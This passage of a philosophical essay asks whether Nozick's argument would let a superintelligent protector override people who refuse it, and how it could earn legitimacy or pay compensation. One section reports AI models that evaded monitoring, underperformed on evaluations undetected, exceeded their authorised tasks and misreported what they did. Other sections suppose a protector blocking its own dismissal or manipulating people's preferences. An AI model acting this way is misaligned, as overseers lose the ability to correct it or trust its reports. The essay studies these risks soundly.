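Rost's objection would hold even if no one were a slave. He imagines a modest arrangement in which a constitution limits the superintelligence to a particular task, such as watching for threats to human survival. People may suspend or dissolve the arrangement, and they must renew its mandate at regular intervals. Even assuming that the superintelligence tries to do its job, he finds that the arrangement fails four of six tests drawn from political theory and AI safety research. He thinks the trouble is that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds.

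A central bank shows how the assumption works. Legislators may know less economics than the bank's governor, but they can see whether inflation is on target and question her, and if she explains herself badly, they can still replace her. With a superintelligence, these checks would fail together, because the legislators could not follow its reasons or tell how well it had done, and it might be able to prevent its own dismissal.

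Rost separates reasoning that is merely hidden from reasoning that no human could follow. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program that assessed offenders' risk, although its developer kept its workings secret. Publishing the workings would have solved that problem, but it would not help with reasoning that people could not understand.

The best reply is that people can judge a protector by its results. On the philosopher Joseph Raz's account, an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. People need to know its record, but not how it thinks. The few simple rules that Yudkowsky prefers would make this easier. In *Free to Optimize*, an essay from about 2009, he suggested that a superintelligence could give people a world with stable rules they could understand and use for their own purposes,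 without "meddling gods". People could then tell when the protector broke a rule, even if they could not understand its reasons for choosing that rule.

Rost thinks Raz's account is the most promising, but he sees two difficulties. A superintelligence changes the world in which people are trying to judge it, so they can't easily tell what would have happened without it. It can also foresee and influence the measures they use to judge it.

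How serious this is depends on what people want to know. They would notice if the number of murders fell from thousands to none. But suppose the protector stops a chemist's experiment because it predicts that the experiment would release a plague. There will be no plague from the experiment whether or not the prediction was right, so the chemist may have no way to show that the protector was mistaken about him, even if its record shows that it is useful in general.

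Rost considered the objection that a framework taken from democratic theory was bound to condemn a superintelligent ruler. He answered that the framework gives varied results for existing institutions, since central banks largely pass its test of accountability while algorithmic sentencing partly fails its test of legitimacy. This shows that the tests can be passed, but not that they are fair to an institution with a mind far beyond ours, because no existing institution has one. Rost also suggested that several AIs might check each other. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted a single Sysop because he thought that one of several AIs would eventually attack.

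### Four ways to refuse

People who say that they refuse a protector may mean different things, and a protector might have good reason to treat them differently.

**Declining the service.** A person can refuse the protector's services and still obey its rules. Yudkowsky's peaceful pedestrians do this, and the Sysop would let them. In Nozick's territory, such a person buys no policy and never tries to punish anyone, so the agency has nothing to forbid.

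A person who enforces his own rights might decide for himself that a neighbour has robbed him and set out to punish the neighbour. Yudkowsky described the Sysop's world as one where nobody can hurt another person without that person's consent, and he mentioned no exception for punishment. The Sysop would presumably stop the punishment, however good the evidence of the robbery was.

Someone may reject the protector's jurisdiction, denying that it has any authority to make rules for him or judge him. He may do so even if he is peaceful and thinks the rules are good. Fehlinger's question about leaving for a private universe was about such a person.

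Someone might refuse a protector by building a rival superintelligence, perhaps only because he trusts it more. The Sysop is meant to prevent this, and any singleton could stop him.

Nozick's independents refuse the dominant agency by enforcing their own rights. They also decline its service, but that alone would not have troubled its clients. An independent need not reject the agency's jurisdiction, since he could accept that its courts may settle quarrels between its clients and still go after the client who stole his horse. He is not building a rival agency either. Nozick discussed people who join rival agencies as a separate case, and held that the dominant agency must let them. It is unclear whether his argument for stopping an independent also covers people who only decline the service, reject the agency's jurisdiction or build a rival.

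These refusals would be harder to tell apart if everyone had powerful technology. Suppose Joe gives up tea leaves and builds an AI that hunts down and punishes robbers. He would say he is only enforcing his rights, as he always did. But if his AI were powerful enough to punish people under the Sysop's protection, it would also be a rival to the Sysop.

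## Would Nozick's argument let a superintelligent protector override those who refuse it?

Nozick wrote about firms that people run, and nobody seems to have published an application of his argument to a superintelligence, though his premises are general enough to allow one. He argues that an agency may stop someone from punishing its client if the agency acts with rights that people gave it, that person's method is far more dangerous than the agency's, and the agency has made the reliability of its own method known. Each condition applies differently when the protector is far more capable than everyone else, and not always in the protector's favour.

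### Who gave the protector its rights?

Nozick's agency grows because people choose to hire it, and each client transfers some of his rights to it. A superintelligent protector could grow in the same way. If a firm sold the services of a superintelligence that won every dispute, Nozick's reasons for expecting a single agency to dominate would be even stronger, because nobody would stay long with a weaker protector. If 9,000 of a territory's 10,000 people subscribed, the other 1,000 would be independents in Nozick's sense.

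But an electorate might instead vote for a protector, or the protector's makers might switch it on. Nozick considered whether a group could have rights that its members lack. He said it could if people had rights that came into force once 51 or 85 per cent of the others agreed, but "no individual's rights are of this form". So on his view, a vote of 9,000 to 1,000 gives the protector no authority over the 1,000.

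The vote may still count if we treat each of the 9,000 as having hired the protector for himself. The protector could then defend them as the agency defends its clients, but only if they were free to leave. A subscriber who cancels becomes an independent, and so does a child of subscribers who grows up and decides not to join. Voters who regret an election usually have to wait for the next one, and a powerful enough protector could prevent it.

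Nozick's argument would let a protector do quite a lot, even if its makers switched it on without asking anyone. He thought that everyone has the right to help an unwilling victim whose rights are under threat. A passer-by may pull an attacker off a stranger who never hired him, and presumably the makers may do the same with a machine. So even an uninvited protector could stop Joe if he set out to beat a neighbour on the evidence of tea leaves.

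The protector could not intervene if the neighbour had no objection. If Joe accused his brother, who also believes in tea leaves and is willing to abide by them, the protector would have to stand aside. It would also have to stand aside for someone who preferred a risk of unjust punishment to owing his safety to a machine.

### One innocent person in ten thousand

In the invented example, the agency condemned 1 in 100 of the innocent people it tried. It could forbid a method that condemned 1 in 10, but it had to tolerate one that condemned 1 in 80. Suppose a superintelligent protector condemns only 1 in 10,000. If a method ten times as dangerous as the protector's is dangerous enough to forbid, the protector may forbid every method that condemns more than 1 innocent person in 1,000. The agency's own courts would be far over that limit, and very probably so would every court people have ever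 run.

Nozick tolerated methods slightly riskier than your own because your own will be slightly riskier than somebody else's. That reason doesn't apply to the protector, because nobody has a better method.

Someone who refuses the protector could reply that it has only the rights its clients gave it. Suppose a small community wants nothing to do with the protector and runs its own careful court, which condemns 1 innocent person in 100. Before the protector existed, the community's neighbours had to tolerate this court because theirs was no better. Nozick insisted that no new rights arise when people hire an agency, so it would be odd if the neighbours could gain a right to close the court by hiring a cleverer judge.

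The neighbours can answer that their right has stayed the same. They always had a right to forbid methods far riskier than whichever one they think best, and they now think a different one best. This fits Nozick's wording, but it makes Ruth's freedom to run a court depend on what other people have recently invented.

The neighbours' case has some merit. If Ruth's court tried 10,000 innocent people, it would condemn about 100 of them, while the protector would condemn one. But the protector can object only on behalf of defendants who don't accept the court. If 200 of the 10,000 were its clients, its ban would spare about two innocent people. The other 98 or so people condemned would be members of the community who had agreed to the court and its risks.

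A fixed limit would protect Ruth better. If people could forbid only methods that condemned more than 1 innocent person in 50, her court would stay permitted even if someone later invented a safer method. Nozick had no principled way to choose such a figure, but the relative limit has an absurd consequence when one protector is much safer than everyone else. A protector that never punished anybody would condemn no innocent people, and every method of punishment would be too dangerous by comparison. Nozick refused to give people a right to the safest known method because it would end punishment. To avoid the same result here, he would have to compare the protector's method only with methods that catch about as many guilty people. A protector that caught more robbers than Ruth's court would still be entitled to close that court to its clients.

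Nozick's principle about knowledge makes things even harder for Ruth. If "the best feasible position" for establishing someone's guilt means the best position anyone could be in, only the protector is ever in it.

If it means the best position the person acting could reasonably get into, much depends on whether the protector shares what it knows. Suppose anyone can ask it, for free, whether a particular client is a robber. If Ruth's court convicts the client without asking, it has not done all it reasonably could to find out. But if it asks and the answer is yes, the court can hold its own trial and carry out its own sentence. Nozick's argument would then support a rule that refusers must check with the protector before they punish its clients, but not a rule that only the protector may punish.

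### Does it need a ban at all?

An ordinary agency bans Joe from judging guilt by tea leaves because guarding each accused client while it checks the accusation would cost too much. A superintelligent protector might be able to check every accusation cheaply.

Suppose Joe sets out to punish 20 clients, of whom 12 robbed him and 8 did not. A ban stops him all 20 times. A protector that knows who the robbers are can stop him 8 times and let him punish the other 12, as long as he is not too harsh. The innocent clients are equally safe either way, and the ban's only additional effect is to stop Joe from punishing people who deserve it.

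In a footnote, Nozick held that an act whose moral benefits outweigh its moral costs is still wrong if an alternative has a lower moral cost and the act's extra benefit doesn't make up for the difference. He was writing about when people may fight over a disagreement, but the principle seems to apply equally well to a ban. If the protector can stop Joe's eight mistakes one at a time, a general ban has a higher moral cost and no extra benefit.

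One could object that Joe shouldn't punish even the 12 robbers, because the tea leaves give him no good reason to think them guilty. Nozick would agree. But the risk Joe imposes is what justifies force against him, as with a man who plays Russian roulette on someone. If the revolver has a catch that always stops the hammer on a loaded chamber, the man is still behaving badly, but he isn't endangering anyone. Similarly, a protector that stops nearly all of Joe's mistakes removes nearly all the danger to his victims. They may still be frightened when they see him coming, so the protector has a reason to tell them they have nothing to fear.

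So the accuracy that lets the protector judge almost every human method too dangerous also removes most of its need to forbid those methods. This is a problem for anyone who uses Nozick's argument to justify a monopoly, because the agency's right to forbid came from not knowing who was guilty, and a protector that does know can't appeal to that.

But the protector might get its knowledge in ways that raise a different objection. Nozick held that a suspect need not take part in his own trial, and that others may not force him to until they have established his guilt. Reading a suspect's mind or searching his house without permission looks very much like forcing him to take part. This is not much of a problem when Joe accuses a client, because the client may have agreed to let the protector watch him. When a client accuses Ruth, who has agreed to nothing, the protector must rely on evidence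 it can collect without crossing her boundaries. It may then condemn many more than 1 innocent person in 10,000.

### How could it show that it is reliable?

Nozick held that people may resist a method of justice if nobody has shown them that it is reliable and fair. A human court can show this by publishing its rules and letting people watch its trials. A superintelligence could publish its reasoning, but if no human could follow it, that would not show Ruth that its method was reliable and fair.

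It could offer its record instead. Suppose testers know that certain defendants are innocent, and the protector clears all of them. If its true error rate were 1 in 10,000, its chance of a clean record over *n* such cases would be

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

This falls to 5 per cent only when *n* reaches about 30,000. About 300 clean cases are enough to rule out an error rate of 1 in 100 with the same confidence.

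The testers also need to know who is innocent, and for real crimes they would have to rely on human courts, which sometimes acquit guilty people. Whenever the protector condemned one of those guilty people, it would appear to have condemned an innocent person, and nobody could tell its mistakes from the courts'. So it would be easier to use its record to show that it is about as good as a court than to show that it is a hundred times better.

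On Nozick's account, if the protector shows that it is as good as a human court, Ruth may not punish people for using it on her. But to forbid people who accuse its clients from using her court, it has to be *far* better than that court, which people would find hard to test.

The testers could stage crimes, so that they already knew the truth. This would work well with a protector that couldn't recognise a test or had no reason to behave differently in one. Present AI systems are nowhere near superintelligent, but their developers already have trouble with this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of its model GPT-6 Astra reports that the model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. It also reports that the model had become harder to monitor. GPT-6 Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating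 information in its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection. The company stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade its monitors. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared the model's architecture would set a precedent, eventually leading to systems whose reasoning nobody could read. Later that month the company shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that it tended to go beyond the tasks it had authority to perform, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It is encouraging that the tests caught this. But the company has also written, in a passage quoted in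 Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

GPT-6 Astra seems to behave better than its predecessor, but its developers have less evidence of how it behaves. Nozick's rule would count against a protector like this. Ruth may resist an excellent protector that she can't check, just as the agency may stop an independent who keeps an excellent method secret. Her case differs from that of someone who refuses to listen to an explanation he could understand.

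Perhaps Ruth could rely on other AIs to check the protector, or on experts who understood some part of how it worked, as people often rely on experts. But Nozick was suspicious of anyone who hands over moral decisions entirely. He asked who could "turn every decision over to an external procedure, accepting whatever results come". He thought a soldier must work out for himself whether his side's cause is just, and may not leave the question to his leaders if he finds it confusing. He probably would not have told Ruth to accept a verdict she had good reason to think mistaken just because the judge was cleverer than she was.

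### What it may not do, even if it is reliable

If the protector meets all of these conditions, it may stop people from using dangerous methods on others who object. This is much less than most people would expect a superintelligent ruler to do.

The protector would not be permitted to protect refusers from themselves. Nozick held that people may do as they like to themselves, though he admitted that the argument from separate lives does not establish this view. He thought a further argument would have to start from the fact that each person has his own life to lead, but he did not work one out.

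A superintelligence would be a harder test of this position than a government is. If an official forbids a man to climb a dangerous mountain, the man can say that he knows his own abilities better than the official does. He can't say this to a protector that has correctly calculated his chance of dying as one in five. But Nozick's view doesn't depend on the climber knowing better. Nozick considered the argument that we should let people live as they choose because we may learn from their example, and he found it insufficient. That argument would not apply at all to a protector with nothing left to learn from us.

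The reason Nozick did favour, though only as a conjecture, is that a person gives meaning to his life by shaping it according to some overall plan. His discussion of the experience machine supports this. The machine would give you any experience you liked while you floated in a tank. Nozick thought most of us would refuse it because we want to do things as well as feel that we are doing them. He then imagined a result machine, which would bring about whatever you would have brought about yourself. He found such machines disturbing because they would live our lives for us. So someone who refuses the protector may know that it would run his affairs better and still want to run them himself.

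Nozick said later in life that he still held this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his last book, *Invariances* (2001), which divides ethics into layers and holds that a society may enforce only the first, a set of rights against interference. Benefiting people falls in the other layers, which nobody may impose.

The protector may not tax refusers either, even though Ruth would benefit greatly from a world without war or murder and would enjoy it without paying. Nozick denied that people may confer a benefit and then demand payment for it, and he added that this is even clearer when the benefit costs them nothing to provide. A superintelligence that already protects 9,000 people could probably extend most of its protection to Ruth at almost no cost.

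The protector also may not police quarrels among refusers who are content to settle them in their own way. If Ruth's court convicts a member of her community who accepts its authority, the protector may not interfere, but it may help a member who rejects the verdict and asks for protection. Human agencies would rarely hear such a request in time, but a superintelligence could hear them all, so it could use this right much more widely. Its power would still be more limited than that of Yudkowsky's imagined Sysop, which enforces rules on everyone, because the people concerned could decline its help.

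### Which refusals could it override?

Someone who only declines the protector's services does nothing it may forbid, because he endangers nobody. He may refuse its help even if refusing leaves him worse off.

The protector might stop people who enforce their own rights, like Joe or Ruth, from punishing its clients. How often it may do so depends on the danger they pose. If it can prevent their mistakes one at a time, it should do that and otherwise leave them alone.

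Someone who denies that the protector has any authority over him, but hurts nobody, already does everything Nozick requires. That includes not punishing people for using reliable methods on him. The protector may not make him accept or acknowledge its authority.

The case is harder if he wants to leave for good. The reason for keeping him is that he might create minds in his private universe, where nobody could ever reach them, and torture them. Nozick would take the torture seriously, because he held that once a person exists, he has claims even against someone who created him in order to violate those claims. But the harm depends on a decision the man has not made, so Nozick's rule about future decisions protects him.

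If Nozick is right, the protector must let everyone emigrate to universes that close behind them, even if one emigrant in a million is a torturer. That torturer might create any number of victims, who could never call for help. Most people would find this easier to accept if the emigrants were moving to a neighbouring country. The protector could instead require emigrants to leave some way for their creations to ask for help, which would restrict the peaceful ones very little. Nozick's principle seems to forbid even this, which is a reason to doubt the principle in this case.

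Finally, someone might build a rival superintelligence. The same rule requires Nozick's agency to let people join rival firms, but it allows a country to stop a neighbour that has begun the countdown on a weapon.

If a builder switches on a superintelligence without knowing what it will do, it may conquer everyone without any further decision from him. He could answer that the machine would make that decision. Nozick considered a principle that protects people who merely make it easier for others to do wrong, such as someone who publishes the plans of banks' alarm systems, and the builder might claim that it protects him too. But bank robbers have their own motives before they see the plans, while the builder's work gives the machine its motives. It seems fairer to treat what the machine does as a risk that he imposes. If so, the protector may stop him when the risk is high enough, though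 Nozick never said how high that is.

The same reasoning applies to the protector before anyone switches it on. Nozick would not let a lone individual forbid his neighbours to form an agency, but that individual has a much better case for forbidding them to build a superintelligence whose motives they can't check. Refusers therefore have a stronger right to object before the protector exists than afterwards, if it turns out to be trustworthy.

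If a builder had checked his machine as carefully as the protector's makers checked theirs, he would be like any rival firm, and Nozick's principles would require the protector to let him go ahead. The protector could not forbid the machine just to remain the only superintelligence, even if Yudkowsky was right that a fight is more likely with two superintelligences than with one.

### What if the protector is wiser than we are?

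People who think these limits too strict may say that Nozick's rights hold only between human beings, and that a superintelligence would be something higher. Nozick raised this possibility himself. We usually think that people may sometimes sacrifice animals for human purposes but may never sacrifice one another. He asked whether beings from another galaxy might stand to us as we stand to animals. Perhaps such beings may sacrifice people for their own benefit, though no one may sacrifice people for the benefit of other people. We have never met such beings, so this view and the ordinary one agree about every case anyone has faced, and we can't tell from moral experience which is correct.

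Nozick imagined visitors who pass through the same stages of moral development as human children, then fourteen more. They can't explain the later stages to us, but they assure us that those who reach them can see that it is permissible to sacrifice us. Nozick pointed out that later stages are not always better, since a person has to pass through many stages to reach senility. He conceded that meeting such visitors might make us doubt our own views, since we know we can be wrong.

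A protector that claimed to have thought more deeply about morality and discovered that refusals don't matter would be in the visitors' position. The claim might shake Ruth, but she would have no more reason to submit than she has when a court won't explain its methods to her. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls the mistake of thinking that superior knowledge brings authority with it the "expert/boss fallacy".

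Even if the idea of higher beings were true, it would do little to justify a protector in overriding people. Higher beings would be permitted to sacrifice us for their own sake, but no one would be permitted to sacrifice one person for others at the same level. A superintelligence that overrides Ruth to make her neighbours safer is acting for the sake of people at her own level. The permission given to higher beings would apply only if it overrode her for its own benefit, and then it would no longer be acting as her neighbours' protector.

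Nozick returned to the question when he asked what gives people their rights. One traditional answer is intelligence. If that were correct, he asked, would beings more intelligent than we are "have the right not to limit themselves with regard to us?" His own conjecture about meaning suggests that they would not, because people can shape their lives according to a plan and would keep that ability even if something better at it arrived.

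A defender of the hierarchy could say that this ability comes in degrees. To a superintelligence that plans for a million years, Ruth's plan for her life may look the way a dog's plan to reach the park looks to us. But people differ in this way too, and we don't think that someone with a fifty-year plan may override a neighbour who rarely thinks beyond next month. Nozick did think it would matter if we forgot everything each night and could have no plans at all. He admitted that he had not explained why the ability to lead a meaningful life should prevent others from interfering with that life, so his answer to the higher beings is incomplete. It is still better than basing people's rights on their intelligence, which a machine might surpass.

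### What if the alternative is a catastrophe?

In a footnote, Nozick asked whether side constraints are absolute or whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and said he hoped largely to avoid the question. He could because a few independents reading tea leaves will not cause a catastrophe. Someone who wants a superintelligent protector can't avoid it, because the usual reason for wanting one is that people might otherwise destroy themselves or build something that destroys them.

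Many people who believe in rights think rights give way at some point. If the protector could prevent the death of everyone on Earth only by locking Ruth in her house for a day, most of us would think it should. But this exception would apply only to people whose refusal makes the catastrophe more likely. Declining the protector's services doesn't make it more likely, and neither does running a careful court. The exception would most often affect the builder of a rival superintelligence, and the protector is already allowed to stop him if his machine is dangerous enough.

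The exception also needs a limit on probability. At the least, the catastrophe would have to be likely as well as large. Suppose a protector may override someone whenever this would save at least a thousand lives on average. About eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to an average of 8,000 deaths. A superintelligence that thinks far enough ahead could probably find a chance of that size in a great many things people do, and could then override almost anyone. Nozick wrote in another footnote that a theory of how probability affects the moral weight of wrongs was "sorely needed", and the exception can't work without one.

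Refusers, like the chemist whose experiment the protector stopped, would also have to take its word that there was an emergency. People can sometimes check a human government's claim of emergency afterwards by opening its files and questioning its officials. If they couldn't check the protector's claim, it would have to earn their trust by being right about things they could check.

Emergencies normally end. Feinberg's hiker may shelter in the cabin until the blizzard passes, and a protector that overrode Ruth to prevent a catastrophe would have to release her once the danger was over. But if the danger is that someone might one day build a hostile superintelligence, it will never be over. An exception Nozick left for extraordinary cases would then become a permanent power to watch and restrain anyone who might build one.

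## Could a superintelligent protector make its override legitimate by paying for it?

Nozick's agency had to guess what it owed, because it could not easily tell how much money Joe could spare. Rothbard doubted that anyone could measure the losses it had to compensate. A superintelligent protector might estimate them much more accurately. If Ruth let it study how she lived, it might learn that closing her community's court would be as bad for her as losing 20,000 dollars a year. It could easily afford to pay her that much.

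This would answer most of Rothbard's worry about the amount of compensation, but paying exactly the right amount does not show that the court is dangerous enough to forbid. If others are obliged to tolerate the court, closing it wrongs Ruth whether she receives 20,000 dollars or 20 million.

The protector's wealth removes one excuse for paying too little. Nozick let poor farmers restrain a dangerous man even if they could cover only part of what he lost. If the protector could compensate Joe for his whole loss, including the pleasure he takes in punishing robbers himself, without leaving anyone short, it would need a better reason to pay him less.

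### When anyone can be asked

Nozick allowed some boundary crossings without consent when something other than a refusal made agreement impossible or very expensive to reach, as when the farmer was in the monastery. A protector might claim the same permission and pay everyone afterwards.

But asking may soon become easier. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and his neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier suggests that AI could make it cheap. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines each person having an AI agent that learns what they care about and negotiates for them. If your child has asthma, your agent sets a high price for diesel lorries to enter your street, and each lorry's agent works out whether to pay or take another route. If a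 neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents lower their prices to clear the road.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues also argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could dramatically reduce the costs of finding people, negotiating with them and making deals. Obadia (2026) writes in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA that AI is already "collapsing" these costs.

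Before taking his vow of silence, the farmer could instruct such an agent to accept, for example, any offer above 600 dollars from a company that promised to close the gates. Asking would then cost a few cents instead of 700 dollars, and the company could no longer claim that it had been unable to get his consent. Nozick's permission would still cover accidents, emergencies that leave no time for even a quick exchange, and people who have no agent and are hard to find.

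A superintelligent protector would have even less reason to claim that getting consent beforehand is too difficult, since it could presumably talk to everyone in its territory at once. If it doesn't have Ruth's agreement, either it hasn't asked her or she has said no.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) concludes that firms could not bargain their way out of automating too much, even if negotiation cost nothing, because each firm would still gain by breaking away from an agreement among them all. People deciding whether to build rival superintelligences might be in the same position. The danger they create for others could then be a reason to restrain them, but the protector would have to show that the danger was serious. It could not excuse the override by saying that it had no way to ask them.

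Krier doesn't think people should bargain over everything. He writes that someone who intends to release a pathogen "is not a market participant to be bargained with", and he leaves such people to the state. A protector that followed his scheme would make offers to harmless refusers and accept their answers, but it would stop the most dangerous. Prohibition with compensation would still make sense for people like Joe, who mean no wrong but whose methods endanger others.

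### Bargaining with a superintelligence

Even if the protector always asked, people might get a bad deal. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran *Project Deal*, a week-long market in which its Claude models bought and sold things for 69 employees, each with a budget of 100 dollars. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the stronger models negotiated better prices, and that the people with weaker agents did not know they were losing out.

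Suppose again that the farmer would accept 400 dollars and the film company would pay 1,000. A good agent might get him 900 and a poor one 450. Either deal leaves him better off than no deal, so he has no reason to suspect that his agent is poor. A reader replying to Krier on the Cosmos Institute's blog feared that a world of contracts for everything would favour the rich, because they would have better agents.

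Krier answered in an interview on the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*. He expects better models to bring diminishing returns in simple bargains, much as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and he would let the state or charities subsidise access for people who can't afford a good agent. This may be right for two people arguing over a parking space, but it is less reassuring when the other side is a superintelligence, which might work out the least that Ruth would accept and offer one dollar more. She would have agreed freely, but the protector would keep nearly the whole gain. Nozick objected to this division of the gains when people cross boundaries and pay only full compensation.

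If an agent as capable as the protector existed, Ruth could ask it to negotiate for her, but a protector that allowed no equals would have prevented any such agent from existing.

Krier also considers people who name absurd prices to hold up a deal. He suggests that the owners in a neighbourhood could join a voluntary bargaining club. Each privately enters the least he would accept, and software combines the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it price. Everyone who sells gets the same clearing price, so an owner gains nothing by exaggerating and may lose the deal. He also suggests that people who keep demanding enormous sums could pay a regular tax on the price they claim.

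The tax would work well against bluffers. But suppose Ruth truthfully says she would not give up her court for less than 10 million dollars. At a rate of 2 per cent, she would owe 200,000 dollars a year to keep something she already had. Nozick would not let a refusal excuse a boundary crossing, and it would be strange if the protector could get the same result by taxing Ruth's refusal until she could no longer afford it.

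Bargaining also can't settle which side should pay. Krier's example in the interview is a rule against noise after 11 p.m. Before 11, a neighbour who wants quiet has to pay the people having the party, and afterwards they have to pay him. Similarly, the protector might have to pay Ruth to close her court, or she might have to pay the protector to leave it open. Krier would start with the rights people already have and leave changes to democratic politics. But on Nozick's view, a majority vote can't give the protector a right that no individual had.

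Krier admits that it is hard to make a deal with a ruler binding. He cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who observed that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to misuse it later, because nobody outside can enforce the promise. If Ruth closes her court in return for 20,000 dollars a year, the protector could stop paying once the court is gone. Krier hopes that open records and automated audits would discourage a government from breaking its word. They might, because officials can lose elections and court cases, but it isn't clear what a superintelligence would lose. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies contracts that AI agents negotiate and carry out themselves, and describes this use of contracts as largely unexplored. Such a contract would protect Ruth only if something could enforce it against the protector.

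### A price nobody agreed to

The protector might skip the bargaining and pay what it predicts bargaining would have produced. This is market compensation, and Nozick's complaint that it is too hard to calculate may not apply to a superintelligence.

Suppose the protector predicts that Ruth would agree to close her court for 30,000 dollars a year after a fair negotiation. If the prediction is right, she would also accept that offer if the protector made it, and making it would take almost no effort. So skipping the offer changes the outcome only if the protector has misjudged her or expects her to refuse. If it judges 99 percent of refusers correctly, it will misjudge 10 in every 1,000. Those ten will struggle to prove the mistake, because there was no negotiation they could use as evidence.

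The protector could expect Ruth to refuse any sum. In that case, bargaining would not have produced a price, so there is no amount the protector could pay her instead of bargaining.

It also seems odd to treat consent as information that someone else might discover first. Most people would still want to vote even if an opinion poll could predict the winner without error. The hosts of Justified Posteriors raised a similar case from the video game *Helldivers 2*, in which the state calls itself a "Managed Democracy". Everyone there fills in a questionnaire, and an algorithm calculates the best policy. One host thought this would be less legitimate than a plain two-party election. Krier agreed it was undesirable, because it took away people's part in governing themselves.

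You may borrow a close friend's umbrella without asking if you are sure she wouldn't mind, because she has let you treat her things that way and can tell you to stop. Ruth has told the protector to keep out of her affairs, so even a correct guess about her price doesn't put it in the position of a friend.

A protector with practically unlimited money can also keep raising its offer. It might offer Ruth 30,000 dollars a year, then 300,000, then 3 million. Refusers might learn to wait for a better offer, so the protector would need to announce a final one. Most people would have accepted by then, and the protector would not need to override them. The few who still refused would mostly be people for whom money could not replace what they were losing. Compensation is therefore least convincing as a justification for overriding the people who would still refuse a rich protector.

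### A payer who hardly feels the cost

Nozick expected the duty to compensate to prevent bans that were not worth having, but that depends on who pays.

Suppose a territory has 9,000 clients and 1,000 refusers, and a proposed ban would disadvantage each refuser by $3,000 a year. The clients would owe $3 million a year, or about $333 each. If the extra safety is worth only $100 a year to each client, they will pay at most $900,000 in total, and the ban will not go ahead.

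Suppose the protector pays and has an income of 10 trillion dollars a year. The 3 million dollars would be the same share of its income as one and a half cents is for someone earning 50,000 dollars a year. It could afford to impose this ban and thousands like it, although each harms the refusers more than three times as much as it benefits the clients.

A careful protector might still decline to override the refusers, because it could spend the 3 million dollars on something better. But if it already has more than it can usefully spend, it gives up very little by paying. And if it declines because it cares about the refusers' losses, its good motives already restrain it, and the duty to pay adds no further restraint.

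One remedy is to make the clients pay the compensation, as Nozick's principle requires, since they gain the safety. Each client would then ask whether that safety was worth 333 dollars. But the protector could stop them from asking by giving each of them 333 dollars in some other way.

Another option is to make the payment grow with the payer's wealth. If the protector had to pay a thousandth of its income for each ban, it would owe 10 billion dollars, or 10 million for each refuser. People would then take up reading tea leaves to collect the money. To prevent this, anything above 3,000 dollars each could go to some unrelated purpose, but nobody could make the protector follow that rule.

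In an example of Krier's, a billionaire wants to close a public beach for a party, and his agent must make an open offer to everyone who would lose access. If 5,000 people each took 200 dollars, he would pay a million, which he might not miss. But a family may refuse the offer, and then he has to hold a smaller party or go elsewhere. Their freedom to refuse restrains him more than the price does. If he could close the beach and pay everyone whatever a computer estimated they had lost, he would have little reason to hesitate.

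Rost notes that if a superintelligence can do any task better than people can, there will always be an argument for giving it another task. A limited budget would slow this expansion for Nozick's agency, but not for a protector with almost unlimited resources.

### Changing what people want

Nozick described full compensation as barely enough to make a person say afterwards that she is "glad, not sorry, it happened". This test is unreliable if the payer can influence how she feels.

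Suppose Ruth would have wanted 20,000 dollars a year to make up for losing her court. The protector closes the court, then talks to her every evening for a year, patiently and pleasantly. By the end she is glad the court is gone and wants no compensation. If her feelings at that point decide what the protector owes, it owes her nothing.

In one footnote, Nozick asked whether we should judge a person's loss by how she feels at the time of the act or at the time of payment, and noted that choosing the time of payment would encourage boundary crossings because "time heals wounds". In another, he asked whether someone who puts people at risk could give them tranquillisers instead of compensating them for their fear. He did not answer either question. A superintelligence could probably make people content far more reliably than tranquillisers do.

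It seems better to use the preferences Ruth had before the override. The protector would then owe her 20,000 dollars a year even if she no longer minded. But if it had already lived alongside her for ten years, it could have started the evening talks earlier, so that she valued the court at only 1,000 dollars when the court closed. We would then have to ask what she would have wanted without the protector's influence, and after ten years perhaps nobody would know.

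We can't ignore all later changes either. A man with epilepsy who has to give up driving may find that he loves reading on the train. Nobody has manipulated him, and it would be odd to say he has lost as much as he expected. Or he may find that he is much lonelier without a car than he had imagined, in which case he underestimated his loss.

A reasonable rule would make the protector pay whichever is larger, the amount a person wanted before the override or the amount they want afterwards. If Ruth wanted 20,000 dollars before and wants nothing afterwards, it owes her 20,000. If she wants 30,000 afterwards, it owes her 30,000. This sometimes pays people too much, but a protector with vast resources can afford to err in their favour. The protector also couldn't reduce what it owes Ruth below 20,000 by talking her out of her grievance, though it might still try, since a contented population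 is easier to rule.

The protector could object that someone who nurses a grievance for years can't claim compensation for it, just as the man who left his books in the flooded cellar can't claim for the books. But he could have carried the books upstairs without changing his aims. Ruth would have to stop caring about her court, and we don't usually think people owe it to those who interfere with them to care less.

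The protector could also get Ruth's consent by changing her preferences beforehand, so that she will sign whatever it offers. This can't always be wrong, because persuasion is an ordinary part of bargaining. Her consent would count for more if the protector had told her how it was trying to influence her and she could end the conversations, and less if it had influenced her through an agent she thought was working for her.

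### What money may not replace

Nozick noticed that a rule allowing boundary crossings only with full compensation would in effect forbid any injury that no payment could make up for. It would therefore forbid an override that caused such a loss.

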